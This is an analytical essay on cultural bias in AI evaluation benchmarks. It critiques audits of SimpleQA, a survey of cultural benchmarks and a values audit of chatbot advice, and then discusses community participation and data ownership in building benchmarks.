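To study omission, they asked applications built on Google's PaLM 2 model which city a person should visit, given an interest such as art, museums or spirituality. They collected 280 responses and recorded which of 22 world regions each one mentioned. Southern Europe appeared in 48.9% of responses, Western Europe in 41.1% and Eastern Asia in 40.7%. Eight regions never appeared, including Western, Eastern and Central Africa. Responses mentioned more than two regions on average, so a limit of one suggestion can't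 explain the absences. The suggestions also varied little within regions. Every mention of Northern Europe was London, and 94% of mentions of Western Europe were Paris.

To study simplification, Qadri and colleagues had an older model, PaLM, write 2,500 descriptions of 50 cities, and three raters marked the themes in each description. Eight of the ten cities with the most cultural content were in the West, while nine of the ten with the least were in Africa or Asia. Economic themes showed roughly the opposite pattern, with seven of the top ten cities in Africa or Asia. They connect this to an old habit in Western media of presenting Europe as a place of culture and Africa as a place of development problems.

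The contrast is between continents, though. The raters found culture in 21.4% of descriptions of African cities and the economy in 20.0%, so the model didn't write about African economies instead of African culture. All eleven raters worked in India, and Qadri and colleagues acknowledge that they may have lacked the local knowledge to judge such varied places. The models are also long out of date. There is also no agreed figure for how often a travel assistant should recommend Lagos to someone who likes museums.

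The method reveals omissions that a test of facts would miss. A benchmark that checks statements one at a time would always mark "Lagos is a commercial centre" correct, because it is true. The omissions become visible only when somebody compares many answers.

### Rival benchmarks and narrow ones

Branford and Kraft argue that people can reasonably object to existing benchmarks even though anyone is free to publish a different one, because publishing a test doesn't make it a standard. To become one, a new benchmark needs visibility and has to fit what the field already cares about, and researchers who reject the usual measures risk their careers. Many locally built benchmarks have failed to influence leading models, which is consistent with this argument.

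The reply shows that influence is unequal, but some benchmarks get little attention because they aren't very good. Calling the inequality unjust requires evidence that good benchmarks fail for reasons unrelated to quality, such as the language they cover or where their makers work. Oh and colleagues describe one such reason when they argue that researchers have to prove their work in English first, but nobody has measured how often this determines whether a benchmark succeeds.

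A benchmark with a narrow, openly stated purpose seems to wrong no one. A Danish citizenship exam isn't unjust to Peruvians. Branford and Kraft would largely agree, since they want researchers to treat every evaluation as limited to a particular context. On this view, the problem arises when someone presents a narrow score as a general one, and the responsibility may lie with a company's marketing department rather than the benchmark's creators.

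But a narrow label doesn't excuse every omission. A test of "Indian etiquette" written only by Hindus leaves out people within its stated scope. Many narrow tests can also exclude many people when taken together. If thirty teams each have a sensible reason to test only American English, no single team has done anything wrong, but speakers of other languages still have no test.

### If every standard is partial

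Critics of benchmarks often say that no standard is neutral. A defender might answer that the critics' preferred standard must then be partial too, so they have no basis for calling the existing one unjust.

The philosopher of science Sandra Harding accepted that all knowledge comes from some social position, but denied that this makes every claim equally good. She argued for "strong objectivity", in which researchers examine their own assumptions as critically as their data. She also wanted them to begin from the lives of people whom existing research neglects, because those who benefit from an arrangement have less reason to notice its faults. Branford and Kraft draw a similar view from Helen Longino and Donna Haraway, who hold that researchers approach objectivity by testing any consensus against diverse and conflicting views.

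The Indian question about shop discounts shows how such a comparison can work. One answer key accepts only Diwali, and another also accepts Durga Puja and Pongal. Both are partial, since even the longer key may omit a festival in some district. It is still better than the shorter key because it keeps Diwali and adds answers that people in the East and South of India can confirm.

Values are harder to compare in this way. If some people think a guest may refuse food and others think it rude, adding both answers to the answer key doesn't settle what a model should advise. Critics can still compare how the designers reached their decision. A judge who hears only one side has acted unfairly even if nobody knows the right verdict, and a team that never consulted the people its rule affects has been similarly unfair.

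### Norms that a benchmark shouldn't reward

Giving local people more say could also mean rewarding models for following harmful norms. Lockwood (2026), in *Equity Bias*, argues that AI systems should reflect many perspectives, but she wouldn't remove the widely shared condemnation of human trafficking for the sake of neutrality. That case is easy because hardly anyone defends trafficking. A cultural benchmark is more likely to face a rule that people of different castes must eat separately.

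Part of the answer is to separate knowing a norm from endorsing it. A model that helps someone plan a village wedding may need to know that some guests will expect separate seating. A benchmark can test that knowledge without rewarding the model for recommending the practice. This distinction is harder to maintain in preference benchmarks, where the local majority's judgement is the reference answer.

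Designers could instead use human rights as a limit on which norms count. Santos would object that this isn't neutral either, since he calls the Universal Declaration of Human Rights an example of "abstract universalism". But a principle's origin doesn't determine whether it is right, and people within a community often appeal to such principles against their own majority. Many Dalits, for example, reject caste rules about eating. If designers treat those rules as "the local norm" because four out of five annotators accept them, they discount the people who know most about what the rules do.

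## Do critiques of benchmarks repeat the imbalance they attack?

AlKhamissi and colleagues end *Hire Your Anthropologist!* with a warning about their own work. They write that criticising and selecting cultural benchmarks must itself face ethical scrutiny, so that it doesn't replicate the "epistemic imbalances" it is meant to address. The worry can be set out as an argument:

1. A critic has to choose which benchmarks to examine, which faults to look for and what a better benchmark would be like.
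2. These choices reflect the critic's training, languages and interests, and the people a benchmark describes seldom have a say in them.
3. A critique can therefore impose one group's view of culture, just as a benchmark can.

The conclusion is only that critiques of benchmarks can repeat the imbalance they attack. Every critic has a perspective, so pointing one out does little to show that a particular critique has this problem. A stronger case requires identifying a specific choice that changed the result and that an informed person could reasonably have made differently. Three recent critiques include enough detail to check for such choices.

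### SimpleQA and the towns of Colombia

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of 4,326 short factual questions. Human trainers wrote questions with a single, indisputable answer that wouldn't change over time, and a second trainer answered each one independently. The team kept a question only if the two answers matched and at least one of four responses from OpenAI's models was wrong. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark covers only short questions with one verifiable answer.

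*Whose Facts Count?* (Zahra, Sk. and Chung, 2026) audited all of SimpleQA and found 362 questions about the Global South, or 8.4% of the total. But 128 of these concern Colombia, and 117 of those ask when a municipality was founded. Without Colombia, the share falls to 5.4%. Counting the countries covered would therefore overstate how well SimpleQA covers Colombia, since most of its questions about the country ask for one kind of date.

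Zahra and colleagues trace the 117 questions to one contributor but don't explain how. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) count 119 such questions in *SimpleQA Verified*, a cleaned-up version of the benchmark. OpenAI released no information on who wrote each question, so they say only that similar questions often seem to come from the same person. A single contributor is therefore a good guess but not an established fact. Zahra and colleagues describe this person as preoccupied with founding dates, while Haas and colleagues suspect badly designed incentives. Incentives seem the more likely explanation, since anyone rewarded for producing acceptable questions can reuse a template for every town on a list.

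Zahra and colleagues also examined 600 conversations from Chatbot Arena. Of these, 76.3% were in English, which is the language of an estimated 25.9% of internet users. Arabic, Hindi and Indonesian appeared once each. Some people write to chatbots in English even though it isn't their main language, but that can hardly explain the whole gap.

The team could reach these findings with little more than counting. To measure cultural narrowness more generally, it built a marking scheme from culturally responsive evaluation, a tradition of examining whose knowledge and values an evaluation represents. The scheme has six dimensions, each scored from 0 to 2, and a higher total means a larger "deficit". A program scored every question using simple rules, and two people independently scored a sample of 52.

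| Dimension | What earns a 2 | SimpleQA average | Agreement between the two people (alpha) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western referent | The question makes sense only within a Western framework | 0.15 | 0.439 |
| Evidentiary accessibility | Only English archival sources can answer it | 1.00 | 0.566 |
| Single truth | It demands exactly one answer | 0.29 | 0.943 |
| Individualist framing | An individual is the sole agent | 0.07 | −0.243 |
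| Global South absent | The Global South is absent or appears in colonial terms | 0.08 | −0.400 |
| Oral knowledge excluded | Only written archives can answer it | 0.18 | 0.758 |

The last column uses Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of how far coders agree beyond chance:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance).

α is 1 when coders agree perfectly, 0 when they agree as often as chance would predict, and negative when they agree less than that. Suppose two coders each find a fault in one question out of ten, but not in the same question. They agree on eight of the ten, but coders who rarely mark a fault would agree on most questions by chance, so α = 1 − 0.200 ÷ 0.189 = −0.06. Krippendorff recommended relying on values of at least 0.8, which only the single-truth dimension reaches.

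A value of −0.400 is far worse than the one in this example. If the coders used only two of the three scores, they must have disagreed on more than half of the questions. The wording may explain the disagreement. A question about a Dutch footballer doesn't mention the Global South, so one coder could give it a 2 for absence and another a 0 because it misrepresents nobody. The program evidently scored questions the second way, since it gave 92.1% of them a 0.

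Zahra and colleagues say these values measure agreement after the coders reconciled their disputes, when agreement should have been nearly perfect. They concede that the two dimensions with negative values need more work, but they include both in the total. They also call the 52 questions a 10% sample, but 52 is 1.2% of 4,326.

### One dimension makes the difference

To show that the scheme could recognise better questions, the team wrote a "counter-benchmark" of 50 items on subjects such as oral traditions and non-Western mathematics. These items averaged a deficit of 0.64, compared with 1.78 for SimpleQA. The difference was 1.01 times the typical spread of scores (a measure called Cohen's d), which researchers usually consider large.

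Almost all of this difference comes from evidentiary accessibility, on which every SimpleQA question scored 1 and every counter-benchmark item scored 0. Without that dimension, SimpleQA averages 0.78 and the counter-benchmark 0.64, and d falls to about 0.12. With only 50 items on one side, a gap that small could easily be due to chance. On the other five dimensions, 54.8% of SimpleQA questions had no fault, compared with 60.0% of counter-benchmark items.

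The scores on this dimension seem to depend on which dataset an item came from. All 600 Chatbot Arena prompts also scored 1, although only 458 were in English and none had a stored answer to verify. The dimension might deserve this much influence if its scores reflected differences between individual items. The two human coders must have varied their scores on it, because alpha could not be 0.566 if every score were 1.

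The abstract of *Whose Facts Count?* also claims more than the scores support. It says that every SimpleQA question requires English-language archives as evidence, but a score of 1 means that alternatives to English exist. SimpleQA's own links include 72 to Spanish Wikipedia pages about Colombian municipalities.

Not every error favours the critics. OpenAI required each SimpleQA question to have exactly one answer, so every question should get a 2 for "single truth", but the program gave 76% of them a 0. Correcting this would raise SimpleQA's average by about 1.7 points. The counter-benchmark would need rescoring too, since Zahra and colleagues say people can verify its answers in published archives.

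The scheme's biggest problem is which questions it marks as worst. A question about the year in which Fazal Ilahi Chaudhry, later president of Pakistan, became speaker of the National Assembly scored 7, the highest total in the set. One about the completion of a university campus in Lagos scored 6. Even without Colombia, questions about the Global South averaged 1.60, compared with 0.83 for the Global North. (These averages must leave out evidentiary accessibility, because no question scores below 1 with it.)

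A developer who wanted to reduce SimpleQA's deficit could therefore start by deleting questions about Pakistan and Nigeria. Zahra and colleagues reply that the score rises because a question requires written proof, not because of its topic. But a question about the year a British politician took office requires the same kind of proof.

### Twenty benchmarks in twenty-one rows

AlKhamissi and colleagues don't calculate a score. They describe six faults and mark which benchmarks have them. Adding up the marks in their table gives these totals:

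| Fault | Benchmarks marked, out of 21 |
|---|---|
| Relying on online platforms with mostly Western, urban users | 20 |
| Letting a few annotators represent a culture | 16 |
| Reducing moral judgement to survey scales | 7 |
| Treating countries as cultures | 6 |
| Assuming that people in a culture agree | 6 |
| Removing context | 4 |

The faults are real, and *Hire Your Anthropologist!* explains why they matter. Social Chemistry 101, for instance, a collection of everyday social norms, includes people's varied reasons for their judgements, but models trained on it still learn the most common answers, as if disagreement were noise. AlKhamissi and colleagues want benchmarks to record where people disagree, and communities to help identify which disagreements matter.

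The table's marks are less reliable. AlKhamissi and colleagues report 20 benchmarks, but the table has 21 rows. BLEND is marked for treating countries as cultures, but *NormAd* (2024), which covers 75 countries, is not. In the text, they criticise LLM-GLOBE for its use of annotators, and BBQ and CASA (a test of AI agents that use websites) for lacking context, but the table has no marks for these faults.

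Other marks seem undeserved. SeaExam is marked for relying on online platforms, but Liu and colleagues had native-speaking linguists collect official school exams. CDEval is marked for assuming agreement, which the text explains as using majority votes as correct answers, but CDEval questions have no correct answer.

One row doesn't belong in the table. AlKhamissi and colleagues list "CoCo-LM" as a benchmark that shows how people perform culture in dialogue, stories or emotion. The work they cite, *COCO-LM* (2021), is a method for training language models, which its makers tested on two general English benchmarks. AlKhamissi and colleagues may have had another dataset in mind. Without this row, the table would have the promised twenty entries.

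AlKhamissi and colleagues left out three datasets that they thought had made significant progress towards plural perspectives, including PRISM, a collection of people's feedback on chatbots. They wanted to keep the focus on broad types of criticism, but leaving out some of the better examples makes the faults look more widespread than they are.

The 2025 preprint by AlKhamissi and colleagues nevertheless described the chosen set as offering "more holistic and representative coverage". The version published in 2026 drops this description and disclaims statistical representativeness, but its table has the same 21 rows and the same marks, and its text repeats the mistake about which countries SeaExam covers.

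Correcting the table would not overturn the main argument, which rests on anthropological theory, and adding a mark for *NormAd* would strengthen it. But the table does not reliably show how common each fault is, and a fault found in 20 of 21 cases does not help anyone choose between benchmarks.

### Advice about marriage, compared with trust in universities

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, criticises models rather than benchmarks, but had to build a small benchmark to do so. In it, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave advice on ten personal dilemmas, such as whether to leave a degree one's parents chose or marry a suitable person one feels nothing for.

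Each dilemma had one English version for the United States and three versions for each of nine other countries: one in the local language, one in the local language with an added sentence such as "I am from India", and one in English with that sentence. This produced 10 × 3 × (1 + 9 × 3) = 840 responses. Two model judges scored each response from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist), and Jeripity Venkata subtracted from each score a value for the country based on the World Values Survey.

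On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the survey value. The gap was 1.85 for Nigeria and 0.82 for India. Japan was the exception at −0.43, meaning the advice was less individualist than the survey value. Jeripity Venkata interprets this as a sign that models rely on outdated stereotypes of the Japanese. If these gaps are real, models are pushing many people away from what their families and neighbours believe about marriage and duty.

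However, the survey values don't measure what Jeripity Venkata says they do. The dilemmas about marriage use question 45 as a question about divorce, but in the Japanese data from the World Values Survey (2023), it asks whether greater respect for authority would be a good thing. The dilemma about a wife's career uses question 75, which is about confidence in universities in the survey's German data. Question 71, the supposed measure of deference to parents, managers and doctors, is about confidence in the government in the survey's American data. Question 31, labelled "obedience", is the survey's statement that men make better business executives than women. These four questions supply the comparison for eight of the ten dilemmas.

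The values suggest that Jeripity Venkata used the wrong data, rather than using the right data and writing down the wrong numbers. Japan gets the most individualist value possible, 5.00, on "divorce", and 80.6% of Japanese respondents said that more respect for authority would be bad.

The scale is also a problem. According to Jeripity Venkata, a 5.00 means that a country's average is at the end of the range of possible answers, which would require every Japanese respondent to choose the same extreme option. But the paper's formula gives about 4.6 for the Japanese answers. The published values were probably stretched to fit the range of countries in the data. If so, a 5 from the survey means "highest of these countries", while a 5 from the judges means "strongly individualist", so the difference between the two scores isn't meaningful.

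The judges' scores for India average about 3.0, which their instructions define as balanced. The advice counts as too individualist only because the survey value for India is lower, averaging about 2.2.

The judges are another weak point. Their scores correlate at only 0.575, and no person checked them. The judges' instructions also name the user's country, so a judge could score the same advice differently for a Nigerian and a German. Jeripity Venkata acknowledges that the judges may share the individualist leanings of the models they score.

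The dilemmas are meant to be even-handed, but they mostly come from someone who has already taken a side. The student hates the degree and feels suffocated, and the wife doesn't want to give up her career. A model that only supports whoever is asking would therefore look individualist. Jeripity Venkata could have tested this by adding a dilemma in which a parent asks how to respond to a child who wants to drop out. One dilemma barely fits the scale, because reporting a relative to protect strangers puts the community before the family, and a judge could call that individualist or collectivist.

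One of the audit's results doesn't depend on the survey. When the local-language prompts also named the user's country, the average score fell from 3.94 to 3.74. The judges knew the country in both cases, so the drop is some evidence that naming it changed the models' responses.

### The West and everyone else

A wrong question number doesn't impose anyone's view of culture. Two other choices in these papers come closer to doing so, because the researchers set the categories first and then made people's lives fit them. Jeripity Venkata placed advice from ten countries on Hofstede's scale from individualism to collectivism, which began with a questionnaire for IBM employees. Zahra and colleagues took their standard from academic theory before they looked at any questions.

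All three papers also rely on a contrast between the West, or the Global North, and everyone else, which their own material often doesn't fit. Jeripity Venkata describes the models' advice as "Western-style", but Japan (4.07) scores higher than the United States (3.52) in the audit's survey values, and Germany (3.38), South Korea (3.33) and Mexico (3.32) score almost the same. These values are unreliable, but anyone who accepts them has little reason to group Germany with the United States and Mexico with Nigeria.

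Zahra and colleagues object that the Colombian questions treat a Spanish colonial record as the true origin of a community and erase its Indigenous history. This is fair for towns founded under Spanish rule. But the examples in *SimpleQA Verified* include the founding dates of Turbo (1840) and Tipacoque (1968). Colombia was independent by then, so these dates come from the Colombian state's own history.

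The contrast between Western and non-Western also hides inequality outside the West. A test about India would count as non-Western even if urban, upper-caste Indians wrote every question and Dalits had no say in it.

Still, the contrast can describe a real skew. "Western" is a useful summary when the region-tagged cultural questions in MMLU mostly concern North America or Europe. The label becomes a problem when critics use it to explain cases they haven't looked at closely.

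### Anthropology's quarrel with itself

*Writing Culture*, a 1986 anthropology collection edited by James Clifford and George Marcus, challenged the idea that a culture is simply there for researchers to discover, arguing that they partly create it by writing about it. AlKhamissi and colleagues use this view to argue that annotators should be able to tell stories, express doubt and disagree. But their own table allows only a tick or a dash, and they don't report whether a second reader would have assigned the same marks.

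Lila Abu-Lughod went further in her 1991 essay "Writing Against Culture", arguing that the concept of culture makes groups look more uniform, and more different from one another, than they are. She added that separating groups this way tends to rank them, with the anthropologist's own group on top. She recommended writing about particular people and what happens to them. The counter-benchmark's category of "Global South oral traditions", which covers much of the world with ten items, is the kind of grouping she warned against.

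Abu-Lughod also criticised *Writing Culture*, a book about who has the authority to describe others, for largely leaving out feminists and "halfies", her word for people of mixed national or cultural background. The book is an early example of a critique that repeated some of the exclusion it attacked. She responded with a better critique and didn't conclude that Clifford and Marcus should have kept quiet.

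In "Can the Subaltern Speak?" (1988), the literary theorist Gayatri Chakravorty Spivak asked what happens when intellectuals represent people who can't get a hearing. She distinguished between speaking for people, as a political proxy does, and depicting them, as a portrait does. One of her examples is the British ban on widow-burning in India. Colonial officials presented themselves as rescuing the women, and Indian defenders of the practice said the women had wanted to die, but we can't hear the women themselves in either account.

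The dispute over SimpleQA has a similar gap, with far lower stakes. OpenAI's rules leave out knowledge that people pass on by word of mouth, and Zahra and colleagues deduct marks on behalf of those people. Neither team reports asking them what a test should contain. Yet *Whose Facts Count?*, the paper by Zahra and colleagues, endorses the principle that an evaluation is incomplete without meaningful participation from the communities it affects. The paper discloses that two of its authors grew up in Bangladesh and one in Taiwan, and that the first author has done fieldwork with Rohingya refugees. This experience may help them notice what OpenAI missed, but it doesn't make them representatives of Colombians or Nigerians.

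In "The Problem of Speaking for Others" (1991), the philosopher Linda Alcoff rejected the idea that people should speak only for themselves. She agreed that a speaker's social position affects what their words mean and how others receive them, and that privileged people who speak for others often make things worse. But she argued that staying silent can abandon people who need allies. She therefore asked speakers to examine why they want to speak, consider how their position affects what they say, remain accountable for it, and look at its effects.

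The effects of the SimpleQA audit help separate its good parts from its bad ones. Reporting the Colombian cluster exposes a flaw that OpenAI could fix, without requiring anyone to speak for Colombians. The total deficit is presented as a measure of how badly a question treats other people's knowledge, but using it could lead someone to remove Pakistan from the benchmark.

### Who checks the critics?

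If every critique needs checking for its perspective, then so does every check, and the process never ends. It doesn't follow that the criticisms of SimpleQA cancel out and OpenAI can leave the benchmark as it is, or that nobody can evaluate anything across cultures.

Some claims depend very little on who makes them. Anyone can search SimpleQA for Colombian founding dates, and two teams with different aims found 117 and 119. Likewise, anyone can use Zahra and colleagues' figures to subtract evidentiary accessibility from the two averages, without a rival theory of culture. Someone checking the result could find an arithmetic error without having to start another argument about perspective.

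A critique can also have a perspective without having an unequal say. According to Haas and colleagues, SimpleQA quickly became an industry standard. A flawed marking scheme in an academic paper has far less influence, so even a badly biased critique doesn't yet reproduce the imbalance in full. That could change if regulators adopted the scheme proposed by Zahra and colleagues, who want policymakers to require a culturally responsive audit before they approve AI systems for multilingual settings or for use in the Global South. Which systems people get could then depend partly on a dimension on which two coders agreed less than chance would predict.

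It also matters whether others can see the choices. Readers can find the weaknesses in these three papers because Zahra and colleagues published their alphas, AlKhamissi and colleagues published their full table, and Jeripity Venkata published the survey values and the judges' instructions. OpenAI published SimpleQA's questions, so outsiders could count the Colombian ones. It didn't publish who wrote each question, so outsiders can't confirm that one person wrote all the Colombian ones.

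Openness alone doesn't correct anything, though. Zahra and colleagues disclosed the negative alphas but still added those dimensions to the total. Readers can't tell from their statements about their backgrounds that one dimension produces nearly all of the difference between the two benchmarks. AlKhamissi and colleagues warned that their selection might reinforce certain academic perspectives, but the errors in their table remained in the published version.

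People can contest a choice only if they understand it and someone is obliged to respond. At present, the people who can do so are mostly researchers who read English and know some statistics. SimpleQA includes a question about when the municipality of Sonsón was founded. A resident who thinks the year in the answer key ignores the people who lived there earlier has no obvious way to change it, or to tell Zahra and colleagues that she disagrees with their account of her town's history.

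## Does handing the choices to communities solve the problem?

The resident of Sonsón might have had some influence over SimpleQA if OpenAI had involved people from her town. AlKhamissi and colleagues and Oh and colleagues want communities to help design benchmarks. Oh and colleagues hope this will uncover "unknown unknowns", the needs and worries that outside researchers wouldn't think to test. But a community's involvement can range from answering questions written by others to owning the whole benchmark.

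In "A Ladder of Citizen Participation" (1969), Sherry Arnstein, who had advised the US government on programmes for poor city neighbourhoods, ranked eight forms of participation by how much power they give people. On the bottom two rungs (manipulation and therapy), officials hold meetings to win people over or "cure" them of their complaints. Arnstein called the next three (informing, consultation and placation) tokenism, because people can speak but can't make anyone act on what they say. On the top three (partnership, delegated power and citizen control), people share the decisions or make them themselves.

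Applied to benchmarks, the ladder looks roughly like this:

| What local people can do | Example | Nearest rung |
|---|---|---|
| Answer the questions | CulturalBench's panels of five | Consultation |
| Write the questions | BLEND's question writers, who had six set topics | Consultation |
| Choose the topics | CulturalBench's question writers | Placation or partnership, depending on who can overrule them |
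| Set the standard for a good answer | IndQA's experts, who wrote the marking criteria | Partnership |
| Own the result and refuse its use | Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster that controls its own speech data | Citizen control |

The match is loose, because people can have a lot of say in one part of a project and none in another. IndQA's experts wrote the marking criteria, but OpenAI then dropped the questions that were too easy for its own models. Arnstein's description of placation is the most useful for judging benchmarks. On this rung, people can give as much advice as they like, but those in charge decide whether it is legitimate or feasible.

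### Advice that researchers can set aside

*The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI* (Qadri, Díaz and colleagues, 2025) studies how people judge AI-generated images of their own cultures. "Thick" comes from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. A thin description of a wink records that an eye closed, while a thick one explains what the wink meant.

Eleven people in Sri Lanka, eleven in Pakistan and fifteen in India wrote prompts for an image generator, commented on the results alone and then discussed them in four-hour workshops. The researchers deliberately didn't define a "good representation". From the discussions, they drew five kinds of complaint:

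- Incorrectness: the generator couldn't draw the Lotus Tower, Sri Lanka's tallest structure, correctly.
- Missingness: images of Sri Lanka, an island, had no beaches, and no post offices or railway stations either.
- Specificity: the clothes in one picture looked more Arab than Pakistani.
- Coherence: women wore jewellery at a press club where, a Pakistani participant said, women go to protest.
- Connotation: all the Pakistani men had beards, which participants saw as a Western stereotype.

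Comparing the images with reference photographs would catch the first kind and miss most of the others. The participants also questioned what developers mean by diversity. A developer might add women in hijabs to make a set of images more diverse, but a participant from Kashmir pointed out that Muslims are the majority there. For her, diversity would also mean including non-Muslim women and Muslim women without hijabs.

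Participants chose what the images showed and what to criticise, but the four authors, all at Google Research, analysed the transcripts and named the five dimensions. They want researchers to "co-construct" measures with communities, yet their own analysis had no step for participants to approve or change the list. They also leave open how developers should use the results.

Hamna, Bhat and colleagues (2025) went further in *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* and built a benchmark, Samiksha, which tests health advice in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. Representatives of five Indian health organisations, four of which already ran chatbots, described what users ask and what a good reply looks like. The researchers turned the interviews into eight topics and a catch-all category, and fifteen paid data workers wrote 810 questions on them.

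These questions differ a good deal from medical exam questions. One worker asked whether women who wear jeans at night are less likely to have children. Another asked what to do when older women at home say a baby should breastfeed immediately after birth but the hospital's doctors prevent it. The older women's advice matches that of the World Health Organization, which recommends starting within an hour of birth. A benchmark that treated traditional advice as the opposite of medical advice could easily score answers to this question incorrectly.

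The researchers still influenced what the workers wrote. After the researchers gave an example about snakebite, workers submitted several questions about rat bites. The team also had workers translate 260 questions from users of a real chatbot, but left them out of the evaluation because many made little sense outside the original conversations.

The organisations had less influence over the scoring. They wanted a chatbot to ask first for missing details, since users often leave these out, and to consider the user's family situation. Hamna and colleagues condensed all the advice into four criteria, which were clarity, helpfulness, accuracy and completeness. Neither request got a criterion of its own. Each model could reply only once, so one that asked a sensible question back would probably have lost marks for completeness. A single reply is easier to test, but choosing this format effectively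 overruled the organisations. In Arnstein's terms this is close to placation, although the researchers plainly meant well.

Participation changed which model ranked first. When data workers compared pairs of answers, they preferred Qwen3 overall, while GPT-4o as a judge preferred Sarvam-M, an Indian model. Human scores correlated with the model judges' scores at only about 0.13, while the model judges' scores correlated with each other at about 0.40. Some of this gap may be noise, because the workers weren't medical experts and found accuracy hard to judge.

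### When local researchers run the project

SEACrowd describes itself as a grassroots community of researchers from Southeast Asia. In its first project, which ended in June 2024, 86 co-authors and 23 other contributors catalogued 498 datasets covering 980 of the region's 1,300-plus languages. They also tested models on 13 tasks in 36 languages. SEACrowd gave points for each contribution, and 20 points earned co-authorship. Releasing a private dataset in a rare language earned many points, which encouraged people to share material that outsiders could hardly have found.

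SEACrowd's *SEA-VL Phase 2*, launched in 2025, asked people for photographs and questions about them, to train and test models that handle both images and text. To try to correct an imbalance within Southeast Asia, it gave 3 points for a photograph related to Laos and 0.5 for one related to Indonesia. A contributor therefore needed 100 photographs related to Laos, or 600 related to Indonesia, to reach the 300 points required for co-authorship.

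Contributors could submit any picture they thought reflected Southeast Asian culture, and local annotators rated it. But the organisers set the tasks, which included translating existing benchmarks, such as one from the AI company Cohere. Contributors with 300 points earned co-authorship of a paper summarising the whole project. Contributors to the open tasks would not be listed on the experimental papers, which report how the models were developed.

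Masakhane, a network of researchers working on African languages, has tried to involve speakers in every stage of machine translation. In *Participatory Research for Low-resourced Machine Translation* (2020), Nekoto, Marivate and colleagues describe recruiting speakers as translators, model builders and evaluators. The work produced 46 benchmarks, covering translation from English into 39 African languages and from three languages into English. *Designing Language Technologies for Social Good* (2021) reports that the team found evaluators had too little contact with the people the technology was for, which had led to unsuitable metrics. The 2021 paper praises Masakhane but suggests that researchers and communities should also talk before anyone sets the research goals.

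African-led benchmarks often don't contain African questions. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines twelve evaluation projects concerning Africa. Masakhane's Uhura, a test of science knowledge and truthfulness, consists of translated English benchmarks. AfroBench, another Masakhane project, covers 64 African languages, but many of its tasks are adapted from English datasets.

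Adan and colleagues treat this as a sign that authority over evaluation lies elsewhere. That conclusion may be premature, because African researchers might have a good reason to choose English questions. They need the same questions in both languages to show that a model does worse in Hausa than in English. Such a test still doesn't show which questions Hausa speakers would have asked.

Kenya's AI Safety Institute had almost the opposite experience. In a 2025 exercise testing AI agents, led by Singapore and the United Kingdom, Kenyan researchers wrote new tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation. But they did not set the scoring rules, and the tests ran on a lead country's platform. The automated scoring was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

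Adan and colleagues therefore distinguish authority over the design from authority over the infrastructure, meaning the computing power, data, funding and access to models. Uhura's team led its own design but used free credits from OpenAI, whose models it was testing. Among the twelve projects, evaluators who controlled only the design had at most partial independence. The two projects with high independence, Sunbird AI in Uganda and SAfriSenti in South Africa, also controlled their resources. This pattern is partly true by definition, because Adan and colleagues count the ability to repeat a test as part of independence. Still, a team that controls its design can't test the next model if its credits run out.

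### Owning the data and saying no

Indigenous groups have worked out a stronger form of control. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance published the CARE principles in 2019 as a complement to the usual advice that scientists should make data easy to find and reuse. CARE has four parts:

- Collective benefit: the people the data come from should gain from its use.
- Authority to control: they should be able to govern the data, including who gets access.
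- Responsibility: those who use the data should show how they support these people.
- Ethics: the people's rights and wellbeing should come first at every stage, including later uses.

Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, works this way. Karen Hao's *A new vision of artificial intelligence for the people* (2022) describes how Te Hiku asked Māori speakers to record themselves reading sentences. About 2,500 people recorded more than 300 hours of speech in ten days, and Te Hiku used the recordings to build its own speech recogniser. Under a licence based on *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship, it looks after the recordings on behalf of the people who gave them and shares them only for uses that benefit Māori.

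Photographs in SEA-VL carry an open licence, so anyone, including companies, may reuse them. This helps researchers who can't afford their own data, but contributors can't refuse a particular user. In *Power to the People?* (2022), Birhane, Isaac and colleagues warn that such projects may mainly benefit whoever has enough data and computing power to exploit them.

Te Hiku's recordings are training data, but a community could hold a benchmark on the same terms. It could withdraw a question about a ceremony that outsiders shouldn't discuss, or refuse to let a company advertise its score. Keeping the questions private would also stop developers from training on them. But the community would then have to run the tests itself, which again requires computing power and access to models.

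A licence also can't protect what is already online. OpenAI trained its speech recogniser Whisper on audio from the web, including 1,381 hours labelled as Māori. In 2023, members of Te Hiku objected that this repeated a colonial pattern.

Community ownership doesn't require a large institution. *Vavanagi* (2026) describes a platform where speakers of Hula, a language of Papua New Guinea, collect translations. A community member with a technical background started it, and the administrators of an existing WhatsApp language group review the work. Members in cities, who may use Hula less but have more money, pay into a prize pool for translators in the villages. The platform also records speech, so elders who are less comfortable writing Hula can take part more easily.

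### Who gets into the room?

In *Participation Is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020), Mona Sloane and colleagues warn of "participation-washing", in which an organisation uses people's involvement to make a project look fair. They distinguish participation as work, as consultation and as justice. A company might pay people for their work and then claim credit for participation as justice.

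One of the projects that Adan and colleagues examined shows how wide this gap can be. A team in Barcelona used images from hospitals in five African countries to evaluate software that reads fetal ultrasound scans. Ten clinicians and researchers from African institutions were co-authors, credited with collecting images, but none had a role in the design or analysis. The work ran on a single consumer graphics card, so a shortage of hardware can't explain the division of labour. The credits were accurate, and nothing suggests bad faith. They would mislead only if somebody cited the ten names as proof that Africans had decided how to evaluate the software.

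Giving local people more authority raises another problem, which is deciding which local people get it. The philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò uses "elite capture" to describe how well-placed members of a group gain control over resources and agendas meant for everyone in it. In *Elite Capture* (2022), he also criticises deferring to whichever member of a marginalised group is in the room. Getting into the room usually takes education, contacts or money, so that person may be a poor guide to what the others need.

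Samiksha's partner organisations work with low-income and rural people, but fourteen of the fifteen question writers had been to university and all of them regularly used chatbots. Caring for older people was one of the topics, and one worker asked how to manage meals in a home where elderly relatives need separate arrangements, but the oldest question writer was 36. SEACrowd's contributors are largely researchers, and even in the Hula project, the people who already ran the WhatsApp group review the translations.

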